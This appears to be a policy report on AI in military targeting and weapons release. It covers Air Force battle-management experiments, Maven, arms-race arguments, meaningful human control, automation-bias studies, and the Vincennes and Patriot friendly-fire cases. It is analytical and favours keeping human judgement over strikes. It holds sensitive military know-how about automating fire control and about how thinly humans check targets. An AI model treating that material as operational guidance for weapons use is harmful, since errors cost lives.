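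In the first, a mixed US and Canadian staff worked through a scenario without AI and then a similar one with it. With AI, they made decisions seven times faster and found three times as many valid solutions, and the software made errors about as often as the people did, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*. Because the staff did the AI run second, practice may account for some of the gain.

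DASH 2, an Air Force experiment in July 2025, tested AI on the central task of a theatre fire control system, choosing the best available weapon for an identified target. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* reports recommendations in less than ten seconds, with accuracy on a par with people's. (Department of War has been a secondary name for the Department of Defense since September 2025.) The size of the speed gain depends on what is counted. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* gives the Air Force's own figure of sixteenfold. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) gives 400-fold, comparing ten AI plans in eight seconds with three human plans in 16 minutes.

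Two of the companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. A commander needs one good plan and perhaps a reserve. About 70 per cent of one company's recommendations were valid, though a single correction to the algorithm would have raised that above 90 per cent. At the lower rate, 300 options would include about 90 invalid ones, and a person who spent ten seconds on each option would need 50 minutes to review them all. The tools ranked their options, so users didn't have to read the whole list, but they then depended on the ranking.

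The errors were also hard to spot. Major General Robert Claude told Breaking Defense that some plans were not completely viable, and described faults such as failing to allow for the right sensor in certain weather. An officer with the right training and a few minutes might catch that, but one approving a plan every five seconds almost certainly would not, especially given automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

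In DASH 3, in September 2025, the software had to draw up complete courses of action, such as a bomber's route with its refuelling, jamming and reconnaissance support. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), the Air Force's official account, reports that AI tools did this in under a minute and that 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. The human staff took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans met that standard.

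Colonel John Ohlund, who led the experiment, told Breaking Defense how hard the Air Force had made it for the human planners. *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (Breaking Defense, 2026) describes unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a disabled warship adrift at sea, which the staff had to solve under deliberate time pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The staff and the software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, but people forgot or misremembered much of it when they needed it. The company with the best tool had reformatted the data and translated the written guidance so that its software could use them. Human controllers added the weather by hand.

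The experiment also compared the best of several tools with the staff as a whole. It probably overstates the gap between good software and an experienced team doing familiar work. Still, a theatre commander's staff will often face unfamiliar problems under pressure, so the conditions were not unreasonable. The result is good evidence that AI can draft plans well, but drafting is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan, and Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use.

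A larger experiment in May 2026, called MASH, came closer to testing the second premise because it joined three functions into one workflow. Tools from separate companies identified what the sensors had found, matched weapons to it and drew up plans. Captain Adam Sochia, an air battle manager, says in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* that one tasking had taken the team 50 minutes to an hour, and that with the software they could do five or six in that time. That is a five- or sixfold gain over three steps, after much larger gains on one step. Amdahl's law predicts this pattern when people still do part of the work. However, the figures come from one officer, and the Air Force was still analysing the data.

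The latest DASH, in the summer of 2026, set less tidy problems, including rules of engagement that changed during the scenario. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* gives no performance figures for it but quotes Ohlund on a move towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Such problems would be a harder and more useful test, since a valid plan can still be a bad idea.

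### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, which deploys at short notice to crises around the world, helped to develop Maven through exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Probasco reports that the corps matched the performance of the US cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a cell many regard as the most efficient of its kind in American military history. The corps did this with about 20 people, the best-known figure for Maven, while the 2003 cell had the support of more than 2,000. In the Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*, the corps also says that AI has cut the time between identifying a target and striking it from days to minutes.

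A hundredfold cut in staff would be impressive even if it were wrong by a factor of five, but the comparison is between an exercise and a war. In Scarlet Dragon, units fired live rounds at practice targets, while the 2003 cell worked against an enemy who was hiding and shooting back, in a country full of civilians. Networks, satellites and drones also improved over those two decades, regardless of AI. Some of the labour also moved out of the cell. At least 21 software companies helped develop Maven for the exercises, through continuing tests and updates.

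During the exercises, soldiers noticed that an algorithm was performing less well as the weather changed, and they worked with the developers to improve it. A fully automatic chain would need another way to detect such a drop in performance.

DASH and Scarlet Dragon measured how quickly people or software did the work, and DASH also measured how many plans passed inspection. A better outcome in war would mean destroying more of the right targets, wasting fewer interceptors, suffering fewer friendly losses and striking fewer of the wrong people. Speed helps with some of these and can harm others. To test whether software should run the whole chain, the Air Force would have to play the same scenarios to the end with and without a person approving the AI's plans, then compare these outcomes. In DASH and MASH it compared people with software, or people alone with people using software, so the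 published figures don't show whether removing human approval would improve the results.

### One plan for every weapon

Pooling weapons has a solid theoretical basis. In the example of three ships with one interceptor each, a shared plan cut the expected loss by half. DASH 2 adds a practical reason, because its scenarios included Army missile-defence batteries, Navy destroyers, satellites and cyber weapons, and the Air Force staff knew little about many of them. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that the first thing that comes to mind for investigating something is an RC-135 reconnaissance aircraft, although a satellite might do the job without putting a crew at risk. Software with a complete list of options would suggest the satellite.

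The list has to be complete, though, and the companies in DASH 2 struggled to combine their data sources into one layer. Some tools failed to recognise particular messages. The problem extends beyond DASH 2. According to CSIS, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in April 2025 that the Pentagon still lacked a framework for guiding its effort to connect the services' command networks. The office also criticised restrictive data-sharing rules.

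A better allotment is possible without giving a machine authority over the weapons. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the battle manager prepares options for a general because the manager has no authority to use space or cyber weapons. Software could prepare those options instead, and the general would still decide.

Approving shots one at a time becomes awkward when they depend on each other. In the earlier example, a modern and an old interceptor face threats A and B. The best plan sends the old one at A and saves the modern one for B, with an expected loss of 3.5. If an officer cancels the old interceptor's shot because it looks like a poor choice, and approves the rest, A is left unopposed and the expected loss rises to 12. For plans like this, it makes more sense for a person to approve the whole plan, or set its limits beforehand, than to judge each shot separately. This is the best reason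 to think that pooling weapons pushes towards autonomy, and it applies mainly when the software has to revise the plan every few seconds.

ARI considers lost communications the strongest operational case for taking people out of the immediate loop. The case supports some autonomy in a drone or battery, under instructions given in advance, but gives little support to autonomy in the software that coordinates them. If jamming cuts the link to a drone, the drone has to continue by itself or become useless. But a theatre system needs links as much as its operators do, and jamming that stops an officer's order from reaching a launcher may well stop the central software's order too.

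### What rivals have fielded

CSIS makes the most ambitious strategic argument for orchestration software. Drones now fly roughly 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides of the war in Ukraine, and Ukrainian forces alone use hundreds of thousands of them a month, of about 400 types. No military can manage that many drones if each one needs several people, so the side with better software for directing them will win more engagements. CSIS compares the advantage of building this software first to that of building the first nuclear weapon. It recommends that the US military own the system, make it work with any manufacturer's drones, and start experimenting with autonomy and evaluating it in exercises, before a war forces a decision.

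The need for such software is hard to dispute, but the nuclear comparison is weaker than it sounds. The American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted four years, and software is easier to imitate. Russia is already building Svod, its own version of Ukraine's Delta, and its drone units use Glaz/Groza, which civilians developed. Russia's experience is also evidence against grand designs, since it has effectively shelved a 20-year-old project to connect all its forces in favour of these smaller tools, which grew out of requests from the front.

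Neither side in Ukraine appears to have handed the whole chain to software. Ukrainian drones routinely use AI to recognise targets and navigate, but a commander still decides on the strike. Russia has gone furthest with the V2U drone. CSIS calls the V2U fully autonomous and says Russia is fielding such systems, but it also says nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy, even in a single platform. CSIS probably means that the V2U can fly and attack without a link but can't do everything a human crew would. The V2U is also only a drone, while a theatre system would have to choose targets for thousands of weapons.

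The public record on China is mainly doctrine. Chinese strategists write about "intelligentized warfare", which Watson's *Algorithmic Speed and The Future of Lethality* describes as putting AI into command systems, information processing and planning more than into autonomous weapons. Chinese warships carry automatic close-in guns similar to Phalanx, and the armed forces displayed uncrewed aircraft, submarines and ground vehicles at a parade in September 2025. None of this shows who or what would approve a strike.

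Ross Coffman, a retired US Army lieutenant general, is more certain. He told Task & Purpose that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran aim to replace people with AI, and gave the example of a weapon that fires automatically when it detects movement. Such a weapon would be autonomous, but closer to a landmine than to a theatre fire control system. The forecast that rivals will let software decide when to fire across a theatre may be right, but they have not yet shown such a system in public.

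Even if it is right, the arms-race reply is that matching them could leave everyone worse off. Suppose two states each think it best to be the faster one, second best for both to stay slow, third best for both to be fast, and worst to be the slow one alone. Each will then speed up whatever the other does, and both will end up with their third choice when they could have had their second. Watson accepts that speed brings an advantage, but draws on the economist Thomas Schelling to explain that when both sides believe waiting is fatal, each has a reason to strike first, even if neither wants a war.

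The reply gives a reason for both states to want a limit, but no way for either to check that the other is keeping to it. The difference between recommending a strike and ordering one can be a single software setting, which would not show up in satellite photographs. A government that distrusts its rival will want to be able to act quickly. It can prepare for that while keeping the decision to fire in human hands, by automating the slower work around that decision and by protecting its forces well enough to survive a first strike. Decoys, dispersed bases and larger stocks of interceptors make it less dangerous to take another minute to decide.

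### Tired and frightened people

Arkin's argument is the only one of the five that is mainly about making better decisions. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), he claimed that robots could eventually follow the laws of war better than human soldiers do, though not necessarily perfectly, and that this might save civilian lives.

He argued that a robot does not need to protect its own life, so it can hold fire until it is surer of the target, or even sacrifice itself. It feels no fear, anger or desire for revenge. It can combine more sources of information than a soldier can, and should be less likely than a person under stress to force new information to fit an existing belief. He also cited a US Army survey of how troops in Iraq behaved in 2006. About one in ten admitted to mistreating civilians or damaging their property unnecessarily, and fewer than half of the soldiers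 agreed that they should treat all non-combatants with dignity and respect.

Arkin also proposed a design in which an "ethical governor" would sit between the robot's decision-making software and its weapon. The governor would check each proposed shot against rules taken from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, and would block any shot that the orders didn't call for or that a rule forbade.

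The main objection is that Arkin compares soldiers' actual failings, as reported in a survey, with how a machine would behave if it worked as planned. Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield, argued that no sensor could reliably tell a civilian from a fighter. This is the governor's weak point, because if the vision software mistakes a farmer with a spade for a fighter with a rifle, every later check may pass. Arkin took the difficulty seriously enough to support a moratorium on deploying such weapons until they could meet the standard.

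Sensors and models have improved greatly since then, and an objection from the early 2010s about what machines cannot recognise is now much weaker. But machines also have failings unrelated to emotion. ARI gives the example of a model trained on overhead pictures of Houston, which would not do well on pictures of Russia or Germany. It may be just as confident in its wrong answers there. A robot's lack of fear does not guarantee restraint either. A commander can set it to shoot early, and it will not refuse out of pity, as a soldier might.

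Arkin was writing mostly about soldiers in combat, while the people who choose targets for a theatre usually work in a headquarters. They may be exhausted, but they are seldom under fire, and they can use the same AI to check their work. AI alone should therefore be compared with a reasonably rested staff using AI. The crew of a missile battery under attack is much closer to Arkin's frightened soldier. The number of strikes also matters, because software that made half as many errors per strike as people but allowed ten times as many strikes would hit five times as many wrong targets.

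### Missile defence and offensive fire

The strongest argument for letting software fire without approval for each shot is the shortage of time, and it applies mainly to missile defence. The targets there are objects in flight, a person can approve the defence against an entire raid, and a delay can lead to the loss of a ship. The closest offensive case is counterfire against a moving launcher. It shares some of that urgency, but the decision to fire is not as clear-cut because civilians may live beside the launcher.

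The bottleneck argument and the case for pooling weapons support automating nearly everything in offensive fire except the decision to strike. In missile defence they support automating the decision to fire as well, because having a person approve each shot can waste the few seconds available and disrupt a plan whose parts depend on each other. The rivalry argument supports automating the decision to strike in offensive fire too, if rivals really do hand that decision to software and gain by it.

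For a planned strike, where a person has time to decide, only Arkin's premise would justify letting software decide instead. That premise would have to hold for the system and theatre in question, compared with a human staff using the same tools. The DASH results make it more plausible that software can plan such a strike well, but the graders checked whether the plans would work, not whether the targets were right.

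## What counts as human judgement in weapons release

Keeping a person in charge of the decision to strike does little good if they only press a key. The launcher gets the same order whether an officer spent half an hour on the evidence or reacted to a flashing light. Witnesses at the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* hearing, held in the US Congress in September 2026, warned that AI can shape a strike while a person stays formally responsible for it. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," said Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, according to Military Times.

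### What an approval requires

Mysyshyn told the hearing that in many cases the person making the final decision may lack the information, time or ability to challenge the software's recommendation. If the software recommends a strike on a fuel depot, the officer needs to know why it identified the site as a depot, how old the pictures are, who lives or works nearby, and how often it mistakes other buildings for depots. According to *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021), operators have control only if they know that the system is reliable and that it suits the situation in which they are using it.

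The officer needs enough time to look at the evidence and ask a question about it. The officer also has to be able to refuse, ask for another picture or put off the strike, and has little power to do so in practice if every refusal has to be justified to an impatient commander.

One test of an approval is whether it would have changed if the facts had been different. If the officer would have approved the strike just as quickly if the building had been a dairy, the approval was not a judgement about the target.

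### Appropriate judgement and meaningful control

US policy requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) explains that American officials avoid the word "control" because they consider it misleading and too restrictive. In their view, it can suggest that a weapon is a mere tool that needs constant human input. The American wording suits a gun like Phalanx, whose crew judge when to switch it to automatic but do not direct each shot. "Appropriate" lets the level of judgment vary from one weapon to another, which is useful for a department with many kinds of weapon but gives outsiders little basis for saying that a particular level is too low.

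Many states and campaigners prefer "meaningful human control", which means people must understand and be able to direct each use of force. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) describes AI as now entering life-and-death decisions, including choosing whom to target and weighing the expected harm to civilians. Its concern therefore covers decision-support software as well as weapons that fire by themselves.

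"Meaningful" is no clearer than "appropriate" until someone says what it requires. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes two conditions for such control, tracking and tracing.

Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. For example, it should report children at the target when, and only when, they are there. It also has to get this right across a wide range of circumstances. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It was almost perfectly accurate, but it relied on the snow in the background of most of the wolf photographs, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

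The condition applies to weapon-target assignment too. In the earlier example of two incoming missiles, the best plan reversed when the staff learned that the power station supplied a hospital. The software tracks the staff's reasons if it takes in the new value and changes the plan, but not if it keeps using last month's values, even if every interceptor hits.

The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Suppose an engineer knows that a model fails to recognise launchers under netting, but regards its use as the army's responsibility. The officer who uses it accepts responsibility but believes that it works everywhere. The system fails the condition because neither person understands both things. This is a danger for theatre software because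 many companies build it and many headquarters use it.

Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, points out that the meaningful human control framework deliberately leaves vague how much a person must understand about the system. Knowing how it usually behaves might be enough, or the person might need expert knowledge of how it works inside. He also insists that an organisation cannot satisfy the tracing condition by naming someone as responsible unless that person has the training for the job and a practical way to act.

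His main objection to both tracking and tracing is that reasons sometimes do not settle what to do. If a launcher is parked near a house, striking now might kill the family inside, while waiting until morning might let the launcher fire at a city. Well-informed people could defend either choice. Even software that responds to every relevant reason would have no single right answer to find, so somebody has to make the choice and take responsibility for it.

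A commander can meet both conditions for control and still behave badly, for example by knowingly using a weapon that can't tell civilians from fighters. The conditions also don't require a person to approve each shot, so they are closer to the American standard than you would expect from the campaigners' slogan. They improve on "appropriate levels" because an inspector could identify a system that fails them.

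### Deciding beforehand or at the moment of firing

People can exercise judgement early, by limiting what a system may do, or late, by deciding on each shot. For example, a naval commander might let the software fire for the next four hours at anything flying below 50 metres and faster than 250 metres a second over a stretch of sea closed to civilian aircraft. The limits on height and speed exclude airliners, the limit on area protects traffic elsewhere, and the time limit forces the commander to reconsider. Rules of engagement set the same kinds of limits, in words, for human crews.

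Those who argue that early judgement is enough start from the fact that some delay is normal in war. A cruise missile flying 2,000 kilometres at 240 metres a second arrives more than two hours after someone decides to launch it. Mark Roorda, whose argument Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss, holds that people can keep meaningful control even if nobody takes part in the attack, provided the commander follows a proper targeting procedure, such as NATO's, and uses the weapon only where it will act as intended. If the commander uses it elsewhere, the responsibility is easy to trace. *Meaningful human command* (2023) develops a similar idea, in which commanders draw up "advance control directives" before they deploy an autonomous system. Deciding early can also give a commander time to study maps, consult lawyers and sleep.

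Others, including the philosopher Peter Asaro, insist that a person must decide on each attack close to the time when it happens. Their best reason is that circumstances change. Suppose, as an invented figure, that there is a 2 per cent chance in any hour that civilians move close to a given target. If an officer approves a strike and the weapon arrives $t$ hours later, the chance that civilians have come near in the meantime is

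$$1 - 0.98^{t}$$

About 1 per cent of targets will have changed in this way after half an hour, 11 per cent after six hours and 38 per cent after a day. If an officer approves 1,000 targets six hours ahead, about 114 of them will have changed by the time the weapons arrive, however carefully the officer checked them. The rate would be close to zero for missiles over a closed stretch of sea, so early judgement can work well there, but it can work badly for a road through a town, where the rate would be much higher.

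The commission opened its hearing with a case in which a soldier decided at the last moment. In Kirkuk in 2004, a US Army squad leader called Nick Ellison came upon two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He made eye contact with one of them, saw that he was panicking and ordered his soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. A limit set in advance, such as permission to fire at anyone using a machine gun, would probably have led to their deaths. An officer watching through a drone's camera would have decided just as late but without seeing the man's panic, so a late decision is better only if the person making it learns something new by waiting.

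Limits set in advance also differ in reliability. Simple software can enforce a boundary or a time limit, whatever the targeting model does. A limit on the type of target, such as "only tanks", depends on the model's ability to recognise tanks, and Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) warns that trained models are unpredictable in unfamiliar conditions. At the congressional hearing, the military ethicist Joseph Chapa said that small changes in the input can substantially change such a model's output. A model that has learned to recognise the usual surroundings of tanks instead of the tanks themselves could break the limit without anyone noticing.

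The commander has to understand all this before agreeing to the limits. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite a list by Dan Saxon, a former war-crimes prosecutor, of what a general should consider before deploying an autonomous weapon, including its accuracy, whether civilians may be present, whether the enemy could tamper with the software, and whether the staff could switch the weapon off immediately. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that commanders can assess all of this just because a procedure requires it. Roorda's argument still works in principle, but only for commanders who have had the training and seen the test results.

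Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, would give software more freedom to sort intelligence but require immediate human evaluation and approval before it designates or engages a target. They accept the delay because it can make the decision more accurate. They also say that only human reasoning can weigh proportionality, meaning whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive for the military gain, but they offer no test of this broad claim. The argument from delay does not depend on it, since a person can catch a change on the ground even if the software is good at weighing harm.

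### How readily people accept the software's advice

A late check helps only if the person doing it is prepared to disagree with the software. This concern applies mainly to decision support, because a weapon that fires by itself within set limits may not give anyone a recommendation to accept. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* for treating these cases separately, since a criticism of one kind of military AI may not apply to another.

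The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine* describes the debate about human control as overwhelmingly normative rather than empirical. Researchers have tested one part of it, automation bias. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran an experiment with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy's. They had five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds in which the aircraft was partly hidden and they had only seven or ten seconds to identify it.

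After giving an answer, participants usually received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. In some rounds, they received no advice. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

People changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. Those moderately familiar with AI relied on it most, with an estimated 29 per cent chance of changing their answer when given AI advice, compared with 19 per cent for the least familiar and 22 per cent for the most familiar.

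The advice was right about half the time, so changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to take advice. The experiment gives better evidence about who relies on AI than about how often that reliance does harm.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), a later study, counted how often AI advice misled future officers. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, did the same task as in the earlier experiment. The study compared them with 702 civilians from that experiment who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the AI's advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on that advice in 20 of 516 trials (3.9 per cent), compared with 143 of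 1,592 (9.0 per cent) for the civilians.

Those figures include trials in which the AI was right. Kahn and colleagues estimate that cadets followed the AI 8.3 per cent of the time when it was wrong, and civilians 18.2 per cent, after allowing for differences in age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested AI as for one still in testing, while the young civilians changed theirs at nearly the same rate for both.

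This is encouraging and suggests that training might help, although the experiment did not isolate its effect. The civilians had done the task three years earlier, when fewer people had used AI. The cadets were students identifying aircraft for a little course credit, so their results may not hold for tired officers choosing whom to kill. The experiment also did not test whether they would notice something the software had missed altogether.

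Real targeting work may also encourage more automation bias than the experiment did. The participants committed to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas analysts using Maven start with a yellow box drawn by the software. The experimental advice was also often wrong, and Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people make more automation bias errors with an aid that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Better software could therefore make the human check less effective, even while reducing total mistakes. One remedy is to have reviewers identify each target before they see the software's answer, as in the experiment, but that takes longer.

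### How many people the checking takes

Checking 1,000 targets in a day at 30 minutes each takes 500 hours of work, or about 63 people on eight-hour shifts. At 20 seconds each, one person could check them all in less than six hours. According to Task & Purpose, the Pentagon's AI chief reported 2,000 targets in 96 hours in the Iran war. That is 500 a day, which would take half as long to check at either pace.

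| Time per target | Work for 1,000 targets | People for 1,000 a day | People for 500 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 hours | 1 | 1 |
| 5 minutes | 83 hours | 11 | 6 |
| 30 minutes | 500 hours | 63 | 32 |
| 2 hours | 2,000 hours | 250 | 125 |

These numbers are small for a force that may have tens of thousands of people in the theatre. When planners choose targets ahead of time, a shortage of reviewers mostly results from staffing decisions.

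The real need would be larger, however, because the staff also have to check the targets they reject. If they reject half of the software's recommendations, 1,000 strikes require 2,000 checks and 125 people. The work may also arrive unevenly. If 200 of the targets come up within one hour and each still needs half an hour, 100 people have to be at their desks at once. They all need training, and some need the authority to refuse a strike.

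The Lemkin Institute, which campaigns against genocide, says that a 20-second assessment is not enough for meaningful control, which has to take account of foreseeable changes in circumstances. Disputed press reports about Lavender, an Israeli targeting system, made such short checks notorious. Twenty seconds is clearly too little for the only check on a target, since an officer could barely read the address. But it may be enough to answer a narrow question. If a colleague spent half an hour assessing the building yesterday, an officer with live video can probably see in 20 seconds whether a bus is now parked outside.

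Adding that second look to the half-hour check raises the total for 1,000 targets from 63 people to 64. In practice it would take a few more, because someone has to be on duty whenever a weapon might fire. Even so, for targets that don't move, a long early check and a short late one together take hardly more people than the early check alone. The late look needs a live picture of the target, and a commander may not have a drone to spare for each one.

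### Three officers

An officer who approves every recommendation is not necessarily negligent, because the recommendations might all be good. But if 5 per cent of them were bad, the chance of a run of 100 with no bad ones would be only 0.6 per cent, so 100 approvals in a row would be strong evidence that the officer was not really checking. If only one in 1,000 were bad, the same run would be unremarkable. The commander therefore needs to know how often the software is wrong. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, asked at the hearing how far the Pentagon was verifying the accuracy of its thousands of strikes.

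A commander could also test the officer by slipping known false targets into an exercise. If the officer approves those too, the approval records who authorised the strike but adds no judgement. This may not be the officer's fault. Kahn and colleagues note that if standing procedures tell staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the error is the organisation's rather than a result of individual bias.

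A second officer sets strict limits and then watches. In the naval example, this officer has exercised judgement over every shot, although the software chooses when to fire and at which missile. Watching matters less than the limits there, because each engagement may last only seconds. It becomes more important over a town, where the limits go out of date within hours, so the officer has to watch for civilians and be able to stop the strike in time.

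The limits also have to reflect more than this officer's aims. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a system can respond perfectly to the reasons of the person closest to it and still fail to respond to those of people further away. A battery might defend its base exactly as its officer intended but use up the interceptors the theatre commander was saving for a city.

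The third officer has a veto but no independent information. The screen shows a map reference, the words "missile launcher, 94 per cent" and a button to cancel the strike. Even with 20 minutes to decide, this officer can't tell a correct label from a wrong one. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* describes the same problem outside the military, in which people can remain technically in the loop, or legally liable, while losing the ability to steer the system.

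The veto still has some use, because the officer can stop everything if a ceasefire begins or if the software suddenly recommends 50 strikes in a quiet area. But the veto is an emergency measure, and the software still determines which targets are genuine. To judge a target, the officer would need to see the pictures, their dates, and a report from a source that the software did not use.

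## What automated air defence and AI-assisted targeting have done in war

Since the 1980s, air-defence crews have had to decide how far to trust a computer's identification of a target. Their record is the closest thing to a combat test of theatre-level fire control, because their systems can find, classify and engage targets with little or no human help. AI-assisted strikes on ground targets have a shorter history, and most of the public evidence about them comes from unnamed officials.

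### The automatic modes of Aegis and Patriot

Aegis links the radar, computers and missiles on US cruisers and destroyers, and Patriot does the same for an Army missile battery. Both entered service in the 1980s with expert systems, which are programs that apply rules written by specialists. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that once an operator turned on the expert system, Aegis and Patriot could engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically.

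An Aegis crew chooses how much to automate. Officers write rules in advance, called doctrine statements, based on features such as an object's speed, height and heading. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes four settings in *Army of None* (2018). People run the engagement in the manual setting. Two middle settings automate more of the preparation, but a person still has to act before the ship fires. In the last setting, Auto-Special, the ship fires at anything that matches the rule unless someone stops it. A crew can use Auto-Special only for fast, low objects from one direction, for example, and handle everything else manually.

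Patriot gives its operators less choice. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator intervenes. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, calls the automatic mode mostly all-or-none, with few points at which the crew can influence an engagement. Hawley is an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years. A contractor's engineer told him that the automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s defence against nuclear missiles. Safeguard was designed to fight at the edge of space during a nuclear war, when almost anything arriving would be a threat. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where friendly jets and airliners also fly.

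Early studies found that Patriot's rules worked poorly for unusual or ambiguous aircraft, so the Army at first told units not to use the automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched it on against Iraqi Scud missiles, which came too fast for people to manage each step. Hawley heard reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but Patriot shot none down, and after the war the Army trusted the automatic mode. In 1992 he warned against relying on it, but he persuaded nobody.

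### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airport. An operator on the ship reported a military identification code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. The airliner did not answer radio warnings. Crew members then called out that it was descending towards the ship. About seven minutes after take-off, the ship fired two missiles on the authority of its captain, Will Rogers, killing all 290 people on the airliner.

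Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's investigation, found from the data Aegis recorded that the airliner was climbing and sending a civilian code. The operator had left the identification equipment set to the distance of Bandar Abbas as the airliner flew on, so the military code probably came from an aircraft on the ground there. Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, and that stress and the expectation of an attack may have led the crew to distort what they saw. O'Connor (2026) writes in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that later investigations also blamed human error by an overwhelmed crew. Rogers decided to fire less than four minutes after learning of the possible threat. The captain of a nearby frigate with much simpler equipment had judged the same aircraft harmless.

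The equipment still made the mistake easier. The large screens showed the airliner's position but not its height, so someone had to read the height off a small display and compare successive readings in the middle of a gun battle. Craig Fisher and Bruce Kingma, who re-examined the case in 2001 as a failure of data quality, pointed to another problem. Two ships had given the airliner different track numbers. The network kept one and later reused the other for a distant US Navy aircraft that was descending. Anyone who typed in the old number would have got the Navy aircraft's height instead of the airliner's.

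After the investigation, the Navy considered showing altitude on the large screens and started a research programme on decisions under stress. The case supports part of Ronald Arkin's argument for robots, since software reading the radar data directly would not have reported a climb as a dive. But the data did not show that the aircraft was an airliner. It was unidentified, flying towards a ship in battle and not answering the radio, and an automatic rule would have spared it only if the crew had written the rule to do so.

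### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot's software got the classification wrong and its crews believed it, but the system did its main job well. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defense secretary, found that Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. The board counted eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success.

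On 23 March a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. The software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. A British inquiry found in 2004 that the criteria for that classification were too broad, because they covered missiles from all over the world instead of only those Iraq might have had. The Tornado's identification transponder had probably failed, and the battery lacked the communications equipment that would have given it a wider view of the airspace. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide and were trained to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

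Commanders then left the computers in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby as a safeguard, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. According to Hawley, they apparently wanted a second look at each target. On 2 April electromagnetic interference produced a false missile track. The officer directing the fight from battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only that the batteries should prepare. Because the computers were in automatic mode, the first launcher to become ready fired, and its missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. The safeguard had made readying a launcher the decision to fire, which the officer either did not know or forgot under pressure.

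The Defense Science Board found no single cause for the accidents. The radio system for telling friend from foe (IFF) performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Air-defence systems shared too little data, so batteries had to operate almost alone. The Board also judged that largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but not this war, in which coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties.

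Trusting the software was so dangerous because friendly sorties far outnumbered missiles. If it had wrongly labelled one friendly sortie in 1,000 as a missile, an invented rate, it would have produced 41 false missiles beside the nine real ones, and a "missile" label would have been right only 18 per cent of the time. In a raid of 500 missiles with 100 friendly sorties in the air, the same software's "missile" label would almost always be right. In Iraq, two of the 11 targets that Patriot engaged as missiles were friendly aircraft.

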